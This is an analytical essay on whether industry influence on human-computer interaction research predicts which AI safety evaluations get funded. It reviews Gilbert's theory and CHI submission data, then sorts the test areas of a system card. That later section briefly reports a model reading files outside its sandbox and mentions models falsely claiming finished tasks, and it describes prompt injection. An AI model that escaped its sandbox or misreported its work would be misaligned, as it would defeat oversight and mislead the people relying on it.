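# How far industry influence on human-computer interaction research explains which AI safety evaluations are funded and published

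## What is being compared, and what would make one field a model for the other

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the academic study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Its main conference is CHI, a name also used for the research community around it. Some CHI researchers argue that commercial interests steer what the field studies. AI safety evaluation is a younger activity, in which an AI developer or an outside body tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful, or whether its safeguards work. Developers run and publish many of these tests themselves, on products they intend to sell, so the argument about HCI might also explain which tests exist.

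### What HCI researchers do, and why companies care

CHI sorts the papers it receives into subcommittees, whose topics roughly show the field's range. Some researchers invent devices, or new ways of controlling them by touch, gesture or speech. Others study what makes a product pleasant to use, how older people and people with disabilities use technology, or what happens when a clinic starts using a new system. Many look for ways to reduce misinformation, hate speech and harassment on online platforms.

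Companies have practical reasons to follow this research. A new input technique can become a product, and a study of why people abandon an app can help its owner keep them. *Capital and CHI* (Gilbert, 2025) describes Net Perceptions, an early startup that brought academic research on recommender systems to Amazon. Many CHI papers include a passage on "implications for design", which explains what product designers could do with the findings. Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe were among the sponsors of the 2024 conference, and several founders of the field held posts in the early technology industry. Gilbert, whose own research Alphabet, Yahoo!, Microsoft and Meta have helped to fund, draws on ties like these to build a theory of how investors' interests shape the field. The ties alone prove little, because it would be odd for an applied science to have no links to industry, and Gilbert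 allows that some connection may be healthy.

### One safety evaluation from start to finish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two common kinds of test. A model evaluation measures how well a system performs a series of tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for weaknesses and opportunities for misuse. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make high-stakes decisions about releasing a model.

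Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lets readers follow one evaluation from start to finish. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release.) Both names refer to the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The harm being evaluated is help with making chemical or biological weapons.

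Anthropic chose this harm in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks that contains two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known types of weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

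A model with working safeguards refuses many of the relevant questions, which hides what it can do. The red-teamers therefore generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards. Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model, which had web search and research tools. Anthropic also ran automated tests and a tabletop exercise. In the exercise, five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists.

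In the red-teaming, each expert scored the model's "uplift", meaning how much it adds to what a person could otherwise do, from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could supply. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measured how feasible the resulting scenario was. The biology experts' median score for uplift was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Because there were so few experts and their ratings differed so much, interpreting the results takes a good deal of judgement.

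Anthropic then treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2. Test scores did not determine the second conclusion. The model had passed the company's thresholds for notable capability on two automated tests relevant to CB-2, one of which was an RNA sequence design task with a comparison group of 57 human participants. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient. It gave weight to the red-teamers' complaints that the model rarely produced a new idea, showed poor strategic judgement and presented guesses as firm estimates. On 1 September 2026 the company released the model, with automated filters on dangerous biology requests, and published the system card, which is more than 200 pages long.

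Two months later, Anthropic released a successor under the same arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again found that it fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but reasonably asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the new model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. If Mowshowitz is right that the threshold is unclear, an outsider cannot know whether 20 or even 40 days would have changed the outcome.

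A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model broadly.

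In both cases the developer chose which harm to consider, set the threshold, interpreted the results and wrote the public account. Commercial interests could therefore have had an effect at several points, and a reader of the finished document would find it hard to tell where. This is not evidence that either company judged wrongly.

### Who runs the test

An evaluation by a system's developer is a first-party evaluation, and one by an outside body is a third-party evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 post-release sources of evaluation results. Of these, 211 came from outsiders, 17 from developers reporting only on their own models, and 20 from developers that had tested rivals' models alongside their own. The paper counted results in the last group as first-party for the developer's own model and third-party for the rival's, so a third-party evaluation can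 come from a competitor with an interest in the result.

The categories also overlap in practice. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, but outside specialists sat on its panels. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, separately examined how well the model could do AI research. A virologist on a developer's panel brings outside knowledge, but the developer still chooses the question and writes up the results.

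Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what each side lacks. Companies know their systems from within, but their statements carry a conflict of interest. Outside assessors may be free of that conflict, but they often cannot see enough to judge the risk. The same group distinguishes evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation behind it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit is more demanding than either. It is a systematic examination, based on evidence, that gives other people assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. (Three of the co-authors work at METR, so the group is not neutral about the value of outside testing.)

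### Why a firm might leave a harm unstudied

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those responsible for it. Gilbert gives the example of social media platforms, which hesitate to make posting harder because posts attract the viewers to whom they show advertisements. Online communities then have to live with the misinformation and harassment that follow. Bengio and colleagues give an example from AI. If a system enables someone to create non-consensual intimate imagery, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product.

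The general argument is that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This applies to research as well as repairs. Suppose a test costs *c* and has a probability *p* of leading the firm to prevent a harm of size *H*. Society gains from the test if *pH* is greater than *c*. But the firm bears only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, so it gains only if *psH* is greater than *c*. For example, a test that costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of preventing $10 million of harm has an expected benefit to society of $5 million. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm, its own expected benefit is $500,000, and a firm that considers only its own finances will not run the test.

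Each of the three features lowers *s*. When a harm is diffuse, thousands of people lose a little and nobody finds it worthwhile to sue. A delayed harm arrives after the company has made its money from the product. When a harm is hard to trace, the victims may never connect it with the product. AI harms are harder than usual to trace because the model's developer, the company that builds an application on the model, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it all share responsibility. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

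Bengio and colleagues make the argument cautiously, writing that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised". They offer it as a reason for concern and don't estimate how much research goes undone. Firms could still address some externalities under this argument. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be third parties, yet Anthropic tests extensively for that risk. One possible reason is that such an attack would be sudden and conspicuous, so much of the blame might fall on the developer. Another is regulation, since the company's compliance framework covers obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. But staff who simply cared about preventing mass death would choose the same test. The economic argument predicts that firms will give less attention to harms that are less likely to have consequences for them.

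### Which questions researchers ask, and which answers they report

Commercial influence can affect a field's agenda, meaning the questions researchers choose to study, or it can bias the results they report. A field can suffer badly from one and hardly at all from the other.

Gilbert's discussion of misinformation research illustrates how industry can influence the research agenda. Researchers who want to reduce misinformation on Facebook need a remedy the company might adopt, so it must be fast and cheap and leave the main sources of profit alone. Studies of such remedies can be honest and correct, but other studies are never done, such as those of changes that would work better but cost the platform much of its income. Gilbert suggests that the underlying question may be how to make government regulation of the platforms less likely. As a rough measure of attention, a Google Scholar search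 for CHI research found 2,760 results that mention Facebook and 795 that mention Wikipedia, although Wikipedia is much more open to researchers. These figures are weak evidence, since a paper can mention Facebook in passing, and scholars have good reasons to study such a widely used service.

The worry about biased results is different. Pymetrics sold software that screens job applicants, and in 2021 a team that included Pymetrics employees published an analysis of that software, with funding from the company. Gilbert relays criticism from the scholars Young, Katell and Krafft, who cite the study as an example of conflicted research. The study asked a good question, one that outsiders would have wanted somebody to ask. The conflict of interest reduces a reader's confidence in the answer but does not show that the answer was wrong. Somebody without the same ties would have to repeat the analysis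 to establish that.

Safety evaluation is open to both kinds of influence. A developer can set the agenda by never testing for a certain harm, or bias a result by testing for it and then publishing a gentler version of the finding. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened a finding.

### Three meanings of "template"

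Calling HCI a template for AI safety evaluation could mean that the same causes operate in both fields, that the same patterns appear in both, or that the same remedies would work in both. These are separate claims, and one can be better supported than another.

The causes of industry influence differ between the two fields. HCI is largely an academic field, and companies can influence university researchers only indirectly, through grants, jobs, sponsorship or permission to study their systems. AI developers can influence first-party safety evaluations directly because they employ the people who run them. Grants and access matter more for third-party evaluators, whose position is closer to that of academic HCI researchers.

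The two fields might still show the same pattern, with plenty of research on problems that are cheap to fix and little on harms whose remedy would threaten revenue. But even if that prediction held, it would not prove that money was the cause, because an agenda can apparently narrow for reasons that have little to do with profit. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. Several large AI developers were among the reviewers, but governments initiated the series and an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. The stated reasons for the narrower scope were the high uncertainty around frontier risks and a wish to complement other bodies' work, including that of a United Nations panel.

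The right remedy depends on the details of the cause. Young, Katell and Krafft want rigorous rules on disclosing financial ties, and Gilbert follows such a rule by listing past funders. Disclosure is useful when readers might otherwise assume an author is independent. It adds almost nothing to a system card, because readers already know who paid for the tests. For those tests, Brundage and colleagues recommend outside auditors with deep access to confidential information. They also recommend requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and imposing a waiting period on anyone who moves between auditing and the industry. A rule from academic research might therefore suit third-party evaluators quite well but do very little about first-party evaluation, even if commercial pressure affected both.

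## How investors' interests are said to shape human-computer interaction research

CHI researchers prize new inventions, products that people enjoy using and findings that designers can apply. Gilbert's *Capital and CHI*, a theoretical paper, argues that the field inherited many of these values from the investors who finance the technology industry. According to this theory, investors influence which technologies companies develop, and CHI then takes on the same priorities through its ties with those companies.

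### From regulatory capture to technological capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the agency that should regulate it. Gilbert's examples include American banks lobbying Congress to roll back protections introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, and energy companies lobbying the Environmental Protection Agency to loosen restrictions on where they could extract oil.

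Gilbert calls a similar process in technology "technological capture". Many technologies are possible at any time, but those that do not serve investors' interests are hard to fund and may never leave the laboratory. Research on them also becomes less attractive.

The analogy with regulatory capture is imperfect. A captured regulator has neglected a public duty, and journalists can often identify the lobbyists, whereas an investor who turns down a product has done nothing improper. If thousands of investors make the same choice, a promising technology may disappear even though nobody meant to suppress it. This makes technological capture hard to prove, because there may be no record of the ideas that nobody funded.

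Gilbert focuses on venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, because much CHI research is at a similarly early stage. Paul Graham, the founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has written that probably at most one company in each batch it funds will significantly affect its returns. Most venture capitalists therefore look for companies that could return about 100 times their investment.

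If a venture fund puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups and 99 of them fail, the last one must return $100 million for the fund to break even. A start-up that turns $1 million into $3 million hardly changes the total, however much its customers like the product. An internet service that greatly improves the lives of a few hundred thousand people is therefore a worse prospect for the fund than an app that could hold the attention of a global audience.

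Gilbert thinks this preference explains why internet platforms came to depend on advertising and personal data instead of charging for subscriptions. It might also explain why investors favoured companies that build massive AI models over federated learning, a way of training models that can leave people's data on their own devices. These examples are suggestive, but each has other possible explanations. Many people prefer a free service to a subscription, and federated learning may be technically harder to use.

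Publicly traded companies face a different pressure, because they must publish their earnings every quarter and their shareholders expect steady growth. Gilbert says much less about this mechanism and lists the omission as a limitation. The limitation is important because the large companies that sponsor CHI are no longer start-ups, so the most detailed part of the theory describes a kind of investor that matters less to them.

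### Seven channels into CHI

Gilbert lists seven channels through which investors' priorities could reach CHI. Three involve careers. Many founders of the field worked at early technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Sun. Professors still move between universities and companies, and some hold jobs at both. Academic projects also become start-ups, often with help from university offices that commercialize research.

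*Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019) describes how the second of these channels, the revolving door, might affect research. Patel and colleagues interviewed senior people in universities, industry and government. Professors had commonly consulted for companies one day a week, but some now spent half their time at a company, or four days out of five, with no fixed end date. A company might expect such a professor to steer research towards its products and deadlines, and the professor's students might follow. The arrangement can also give researchers access to important practical problems, and to data and engineers that a university lacks. Patel and colleagues had no detailed measurements of either effect, and they discussed computing research in general, with examples from AI, health and autonomous vehicles.

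Companies can also influence research through funding. They offer grants for research that suits their plans, and Meta has run funding competitions for "research aligned with our mission". Gilbert is unsure whether such competitions are meant to change research, build relationships with professors and students, or produce good publicity. Companies can also take part in public funding, as Amazon did when it was a founding partner in a US National Science Foundation programme on fairness in AI.

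Companies also sponsor the conference itself. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) documents 19,124 sponsorship relationships between 3,474 companies and 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. Wang scored the conferences with an algorithm related to Google's PageRank. A conference scores highly if it attracts many regular sponsors, especially companies that support other high-scoring conferences. Wang then compared these scores with the h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a conference's recent papers. Human-centred computing was one of the two fields whose standing with sponsors most exceeded their standing by citations.

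Companies therefore seem to find HCI unusually attractive, although the h5-index data covered only nine conferences in that category. Wang did not examine whether sponsorship changed what researchers studied. Sponsors typically choose conferences whose topics already interest them, so they may be funding a research agenda they did not create. Selective support could still matter because, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out, an industry can undermine science by supporting honest researchers whose work happens to suit it.

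The sixth channel is the convention that a CHI paper should end with "implications for design", which Gilbert regards as a direct link between research and the return on capital. Dourish criticised the same convention almost twenty years earlier, in *Implications for Design* (2006), for a different reason. Dourish was concerned with ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among a group of people to understand life from their point of view. Informal evidence suggested that ethnographic papers without a design section received worse reviews.

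Dourish thought this made designers the judges of social research and reduced ethnographers to suppliers of facts for a product specification. One of Dourish's examples is Miller and Slater's study of internet use in Trinidad. Many Trinidadians had emigrated, and the internet helped them keep up the family and social contact that was central to their sense of being Trinidadian. The study was valuable because it questioned the usual separation between online and everyday life, and a list of product recommendations would have missed the point. Dourish added that sometimes the most useful conclusion is that nobody should build a certain product.

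Dourish objected mainly that the convention misunderstands what ethnography is for. Among several related concerns, he pointed to unequal power between disciplines, since engineers receive larger grants than social scientists and the engineers' priorities tend to win. He did not base this criticism on company profits. The convention may well be useful to companies, but that does not show that they caused it.

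The last channel is research on systems that companies already own. A researcher who wants to improve Facebook has to work within the limits of Facebook's business, as in Gilbert's example of misinformation remedies that must be fast and cheap. This constraint could affect someone who has never received a company grant or worked in industry, so disclosure of financial ties would not reveal it.

### Four forms of research

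Gilbert divides the research that results from technological capture into four broad forms.

Market-creating research could lead to new products or companies. Gilbert argues that communities like CHI have often worked out what people could do with a technology once it improves, such as when cameras become cheap or drones become light enough to carry objects around a house. The US National Science Foundation and UIST, another HCI research community, claim credit for research behind Apple's iOS devices, but most of the profits went to Apple's shareholders.

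Market-expanding research helps companies gain or keep customers. It includes much of the work on user experience, as well as studies of what makes people spend longer on a platform. It can also include research on how people in other countries use technology, because companies often need to adapt their products to expand abroad.

The term "market-aligned research" is narrower than it sounds, covering only research that puts technology into especially lucrative markets. Gilbert's examples are health, ageing and games. A market-shaped agenda, meaning any research priorities that commercial interests steer, could include all four forms. For ageing, Gilbert cites a United Nations estimate that one person in six will be over 65 by 2050, up from one in 11 in 2019. For health, Gilbert cites a 114.3% rise in US medical prices from 2000 to 2023, compared with 80.8% for consumer goods and services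 overall. Rising prices do not necessarily mean high profits, however, and Gilbert gives no figures for games.

Externality-reducing research tries to reduce the harm that commercial technology does to others. Examples include detecting hate speech, protecting privacy, and adapting products for people whom the original designers neglected, such as people with disabilities or transgender people. Gilbert accepts that, unlike the other forms, this research often contributes little directly to profits. It may still serve companies if cheap academic remedies help them avoid regulation.

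Gilbert's examples of each form are CHI subcommittees. The table combines Gilbert's grouping of these subcommittees with 2026 conference results from *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes* (Mayer and Freeman, 2026). The totals and acceptance rates for each form are calculated from those results.

| Form | Gilbert's example subcommittees | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
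| Market-creating | Interacting with Devices; Developing Novel Devices; Blending Interaction | 958 | 26.8% |
| Market-expanding | Interaction Beyond the Individual; Understanding People; User Experience and Usability | 1,975 | 27.2% |
| Market-aligned | Accessibility and Aging; Games and Play; Health | 1,176 | 23.8% |
| Externality-reducing | Privacy and Security; Specific Applications Areas; Accessibility and Aging; Interaction Beyond the Individual; Critical Computing | 1,845 | 29.6% |
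| None | Computational Interaction; Design; Learning; Visualization | 1,547 | 20.3% |

Two subcommittees appear twice in the table, so the rows add up to more than the 6,730 papers that CHI received. The table shows how many papers each group of subcommittees received, but not how much of that research serves investors, because a health subcommittee can receive papers with no commercial value and a design subcommittee can receive papers that lead to a start-up.

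### Does the evidence support the theory?

Gilbert uses frame analysis, a close reading that looks for the assumptions and values behind a text, to study the descriptions in CHI 2025's *Selecting a Subcommittee* and the papers it gives as examples. This is a reasonable way to study what a field says it values. It can show that a subcommittee wants the same things as investors, but it cannot establish that the subcommittee wants them because of investors.

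CHI values novelty, which Gilbert argues technical HCI inherited from investors' interest in new products and companies. But historians and pure mathematicians also want original work, even though venture capitalists take little interest in most of it. Supporting the theory would require evidence that technical HCI values novelty more than similar fields with weaker commercial ties, or values a different kind of novelty.

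Some of the descriptions can also be read another way. The Blending Interaction subcommittee asks for "enabling" contributions, which Gilbert connects with technologies that start-ups could manufacture and sell. CHI 2025 defines them as resources for building future interactive systems, including datasets, tools and programming languages, and asks reviewers to consider how well the research community can share them. A start-up might benefit from a free dataset, but the description seems aimed at other researchers.

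Similar doubts apply to useful research in general. A study that makes a medical device easier to use might increase the manufacturer's sales. It might also keep nurses from making dangerous mistakes, and a public health service could have funded it for that reason. The commercial and humanitarian explanations both predict such a study. Their predictions differ when a problem is serious but offers little profit, or when a remedy would cost companies money, so those cases test the explanations better than research that benefits everyone.

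The four forms are also flexible enough that one research area can fit more than one of them. Accessibility and Aging counts as market-aligned because older people are a large market, and as externality-reducing because companies have neglected some users. Interaction Beyond the Individual is both market-expanding and externality-reducing. This overlap is acceptable in a loose description of a field, but it makes the theory hard to test. Few results could count against the theory if it is supported both by research that earns money and by research that repairs the damage from earning money.

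The scheme leaves out four of the 16 subcommittees. These four received 23% of all submissions in 2026, and one of them, Learning, was the largest subcommittee at the conference. Gilbert calls the chosen subcommittees representative and does not claim to cover everything CHI has published. Still, a reader could easily describe education as a lucrative market and call Learning market-aligned, and the paper gives no rule for deciding whether to do so.

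Gilbert recognises that some CHI research falls outside all four forms, such as studies of community activism, open-source software and Wikipedia. The evidence that such work is relatively rare includes Gilbert's Google Scholar search, which returned about 3.5 times as many results for Facebook as for Wikipedia. Besides passing mentions, Facebook's total would include papers that hardly serve investors, such as one calling for the company's break-up. Comparing two websites also cannot show what fraction of the field lies outside commercial interests.

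### Rigour and critical computing

One objection Gilbert considers is that CHI has values of its own. Much early CHI research grew out of psychology, where researchers valued careful experiments and statistics, and few people would attribute that concern for rigour to investors. Gilbert partly agrees, replying that investors are the source of many, but not all, of CHI's most essential values. This concession makes the theory more plausible but leaves open how to decide which values are essential.

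The other objection is that the field has outgrown its commercial origins. Since 2021, CHI has had a subcommittee on Critical Computing, Sustainability, and Social Justice, whose themes have no obvious appeal to investors. Gilbert replies that the subcommittee is quite small and that an earlier analysis of CHI publications found few papers of this kind. This reply does not fit well with the four forms, because Gilbert also lists the subcommittee as an example of one of them, externality-reducing research.

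More recent figures make the reply less convincing. According to CHI 2025, submissions to Critical Computing rose from 194 in 2024 to 270 in 2025. *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, 2025) reports 408 for the 2026 conference. Part of this growth occurred because the conference grew, but the subcommittee's share of submissions also rose, from about 4.8% in 2024 to 6.1% in 2026. Critical Computing was slightly larger than the average 2026 subcommittee, which received 374 papers across a field of 18. Developing Novel Devices, one of the market-creating examples, received 135 and had barely grown since 2024.

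Critical Computing also had the highest acceptance rate. Mayer and Freeman report that CHI accepted 137 of the 408 Critical Computing submissions, or 33.6%, compared with 25.3% overall and 20.7% for Health. If reviewers generally favoured research with commercial value, one might have expected Critical Computing to have a relatively low rate.

Mayer and Freeman warn that differences in desk rejections, in which a paper fails before full review, can skew comparisons of these rates between subcommittees. Most of Critical Computing's advantage arose in the first round, which includes desk rejections. In that round, 51.0% of its papers advanced, compared with 38.7% overall. Acceptance rates for revised and resubmitted papers were much closer, at 67.5% for Critical Computing and 65.5% overall. Authors may also send critical papers to this subcommittee because they expect sympathetic reviewers.

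Acceptance rates cover only the papers that people wrote, whereas Gilbert's theory is mainly about projects that researchers never start because the technology has no backer or because a company would never adopt the result. A critical paper can be accepted easily while an expensive attempt to build an alternative to Facebook gets no funding. The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against the claim that critical work is marginal at CHI, but they leave the wider theory largely untested.

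Company employees have some say over which papers CHI accepts. The 2025 list of associate chairs, who recruit reviewers and help decide on papers, includes staff from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Adobe. In the Blending Interaction subcommittee, eight of the 58 associate chairs worked for Apple, Google or Adobe, and in Accessibility and Aging, three of 49 worked for Google or Microsoft. Gilbert does not list reviewing among the seven channels. Company staff were too few in these two subcommittees to control the decisions by themselves, although academic colleagues could share their priorities or have company ties of their own.

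### The field's own debate about industry money

HCI researchers were arguing about industry money well before Gilbert's paper. In 2019, the Critical Platform Studies Group, with Lilly Irani, Niloufar Salehi and others, organised the panel *Patron or Poison?* at CSCW, a conference on how people work and communicate through computers. The organisers acknowledged that industry funding plays a key role in bringing the community together and supporting it, but they evidently thought that HCI might learn from fields with longer experience of the problem. Their reading list included a systematic review of industry sponsorship in medicine and *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of how a few scientists obscured the evidence on tobacco and global warming.

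*SurveillanceCapitalism@CHI* (Borning, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) describes a panel proposed for CHI 2020 on companies that offer free services and earn money from personal data and advertising. The organisers invited more than half a dozen industry researchers. All considered the topic important, but none would take part, and some indicated that speaking so publicly would put them in too difficult a position. Gilbert's seven channels do not quite cover this difficulty. The organisers also tried a title without the phrase "surveillance capitalism", but other researchers then found it unclear what the panel was about.

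This is a small piece of evidence, but it concerns behaviour, which cannot be inferred from the subcommittee descriptions. A researcher can agree that a question matters and still avoid discussing it in public. The refusals suggest that there can be more concern inside companies than is apparent at a conference, though they do not show that these people changed their research.

The academics on the proposed panel disclosed their own industry ties. Borning had received grants and gifts from Google, and three of Borning's doctoral students had worked there. Friedman helped direct a laboratory that had funding from Microsoft. Both still proposed a public discussion of these companies' business model. Gilbert, who has also received money from large technology firms, is in a similar position. Financial ties evidently do not always prevent criticism, whatever their average effect.

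Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, describe how companies can influence research without paying for it. In a technology hype cycle, investment and expectations rise rapidly, then collapse, and the surviving companies gradually develop useful products. Researchers have an incentive to join in because publications bring prestige, grants and jobs. Those who publish early on a fashionable technology can gain much as early investors do. Sramek and Yatani point to the hundreds of papers at CHI 2024 on new applications of generative AI, and compare the growth in publications with the rising value of companies such as OpenAI.

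The comparison is plausible, but it does not distinguish hype from ordinary curiosity. Once many people began to use chatbots, a field that studies how people use computers had good reason to study them, regardless of OpenAI's valuation. It would be more useful to ask whether researchers studied the harms as much as the new applications. Sramek and Yatani think researchers often engaged uncritically, but they do not classify the papers to measure how often.

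Sramek and Yatani recommend that researchers discuss a technology's costs alongside its benefits, and examine its parts instead of treating "AI" as a single thing. They also suggest that researchers could move to neglected topics as evidence of harm accumulates. But they warn that criticism can add to the hype, and argue that talk of a distant AI catastrophe attracts attention and investment. They think researchers are right to avoid theoretical dangers that have no empirical basis. Following that advice too strictly could be risky, since a danger may lack evidence only because nobody has looked for it.

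Gilbert's own recommendations are more about what CHI rewards. The field could ask authors for "implications for society" instead of implications for design, or issue special calls for work on open-source software. It could also foster systems such as Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review the people who hire them. Gilbert reasons that commercially attractive research will probably happen anyway, so extra support achieves more elsewhere. Gilbert objects to passively accepting investors' values as scientific ones, but does not want CHI to cut all its ties with industry, and notes that many other academic fields without such ties have languished by comparison.

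The discussion has since moved towards AI and become more international. *The Global Impact of Generative AI on the HCI Landscape* (Freeman, Lampe and colleagues, 2026) proposed a CHI 2026 panel on how generative AI affects teaching, relations with industry and research funding in different regions. This time the proposed panellists included industry experts, although the subject was less directly critical of their employers than in 2020.

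Gilbert's argument draws mainly on North America, and an international comparison would help to fill that gap. Volker Wulf, the German member of the 2020 panel, reported that most of the money for their research came from German ministries, the German Science Foundation and the European Commission, and that none came from companies with the advertising-based business model under discussion. If company grants are an important cause of CHI's priorities, researchers with mostly public funding should choose noticeably different topics from American colleagues who depend more on technology companies.

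## What the theory predicts about safety evaluations

Gilbert's four forms describe academic research, but a reader can also apply them to a developer's tests. A test is market-creating if it helps the business launch a new product, market-expanding if it helps keep or gain users, market-aligned if it helps the business enter a lucrative sector, and externality-reducing if it helps limit harm to others.

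### Sorting the tests in one system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas of testing. Gilbert gives no rule for borderline cases, but a workable one is to ask who would suffer most if the developer skipped a test and missed a problem. If outsiders would suffer most, the test is externality-reducing, whereas if customers would, it mainly helps the developer keep them.

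Among the seven areas, agentic tests examine a model that acts by itself, for example by writing and running code. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including whether it deceives people or evades oversight. Model welfare concerns whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. The page counts below come from the card's table of contents.

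| Test area | Pages | Main function for the business | Where the sorting is uncertain |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Limiting harm to others | The company also uses these tests to decide on release |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Limiting harm to others | The same skills are a selling point |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Limiting harm to others | Mental health tests mainly protect users |
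| Agentic safety | 13 | Limiting harm to others; keeping users | Some attacks target the customer |
| Alignment | 49 | Limiting harm to others; keeping users | A deceptive model can hurt either group |
| Model welfare | 27 | None that is obvious | If models have interests, they could count as "others" |
| Capabilities | 40 | Opening products; keeping users; entering lucrative sectors | These are mostly not safety tests |

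Agentic safety evaluations serve two main functions, each with its own kind of test. One measures whether the model helps a malicious user, such as someone running a covert influence campaign. The other measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for another person. The victim of prompt injection is often the customer, who therefore has a reason to choose a more resistant product.

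The alignment chapter is harder to divide. If a model falsely claims to have finished a task, it wastes the customer's money. If it breaks out of its test environment, as Mythos 5.1 did when it read files outside its sandbox during an outside partner's tests, other people's systems could be at risk. Mental health tests are difficult for a different reason: a person in crisis is a user but probably can't compare chatbots for safety, so the ordinary pressure to keep customers may protect them very little.

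The sorting can also depend on which chapter a developer puts a test in. Anthropic reports HealthBench, a test of how well a model handles health questions, in its capabilities chapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts it with mental health tests in a separate health chapter, between the chapters on robustness and hallucinations. Better answers to medical questions could protect patients and also help sell a model to hospitals.

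### One cybersecurity test, several purposes

Gilbert counts research on privacy and security as externality-reducing, but the cybersecurity tests also measure skills with commercial uses. Anthropic used four main tests of offensive skill, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A high score suggests that criminals could use the model to attack software, and also that defenders could use it to find flaws first. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for vulnerabilities.

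OpenAI's documents also present cybersecurity capabilities as both a product feature and a risk. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch announcement of 17 November 2026, has a section on these capabilities alongside others on professional documents and computer use. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, treats them as a possible source of severe harm. OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

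A single test can reassure a regulator that the company has looked for a danger and persuade a government agency that the model would help defend its networks. It can also protect the public if the company restricts access because of the result. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then, to expand defensive use, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This reduced the chance of misuse and may also have helped build a market among defenders.

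The test alone does not show which purpose mattered most to the company. Cases where the purposes conflict are more informative, such as a test that would protect the public but that no customer or regulator has asked for.

### The closest counterpart is externality-reducing research

Excluding capabilities and model welfare, the card has 125 pages of safety results. About 63 deal mainly with harm to outsiders and 13 with harm to users, while the 49 on alignment deal with both. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, since an exercise that took experts days may fill only a page or two. Still, no safety chapter is mainly about entering a lucrative sector.

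The tests that most resemble market-aligned research are in the capabilities chapter. They cover healthcare, the life sciences and legal work, and a good score could help win customers in those sectors. Gilbert lists academic work on false information from ChatGPT and on bias in AI systems that companies developed quickly under externality-reducing research, which also supports this division.

Safety tests help a company release its product, so one could object that they are market-creating. Anthropic, for example, says that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. But these safeguards have commercial value only because an unprotected model could harm other people, and the company might then face blame, lawsuits or regulation. Similarly, an emissions test is still about pollution, even though a factory may need to do one before it can open.

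The objection does identify a difference from HCI. HCI research on reducing externalities often has little connection to revenue, and researchers assume that platforms will spend little on the problem. A developer's pre-release evaluation is tied much more closely to revenue because it may delay the product's release. Developers therefore have more reason to fund these tests than social media companies had to fund misinformation research, and more reason to care about the results.

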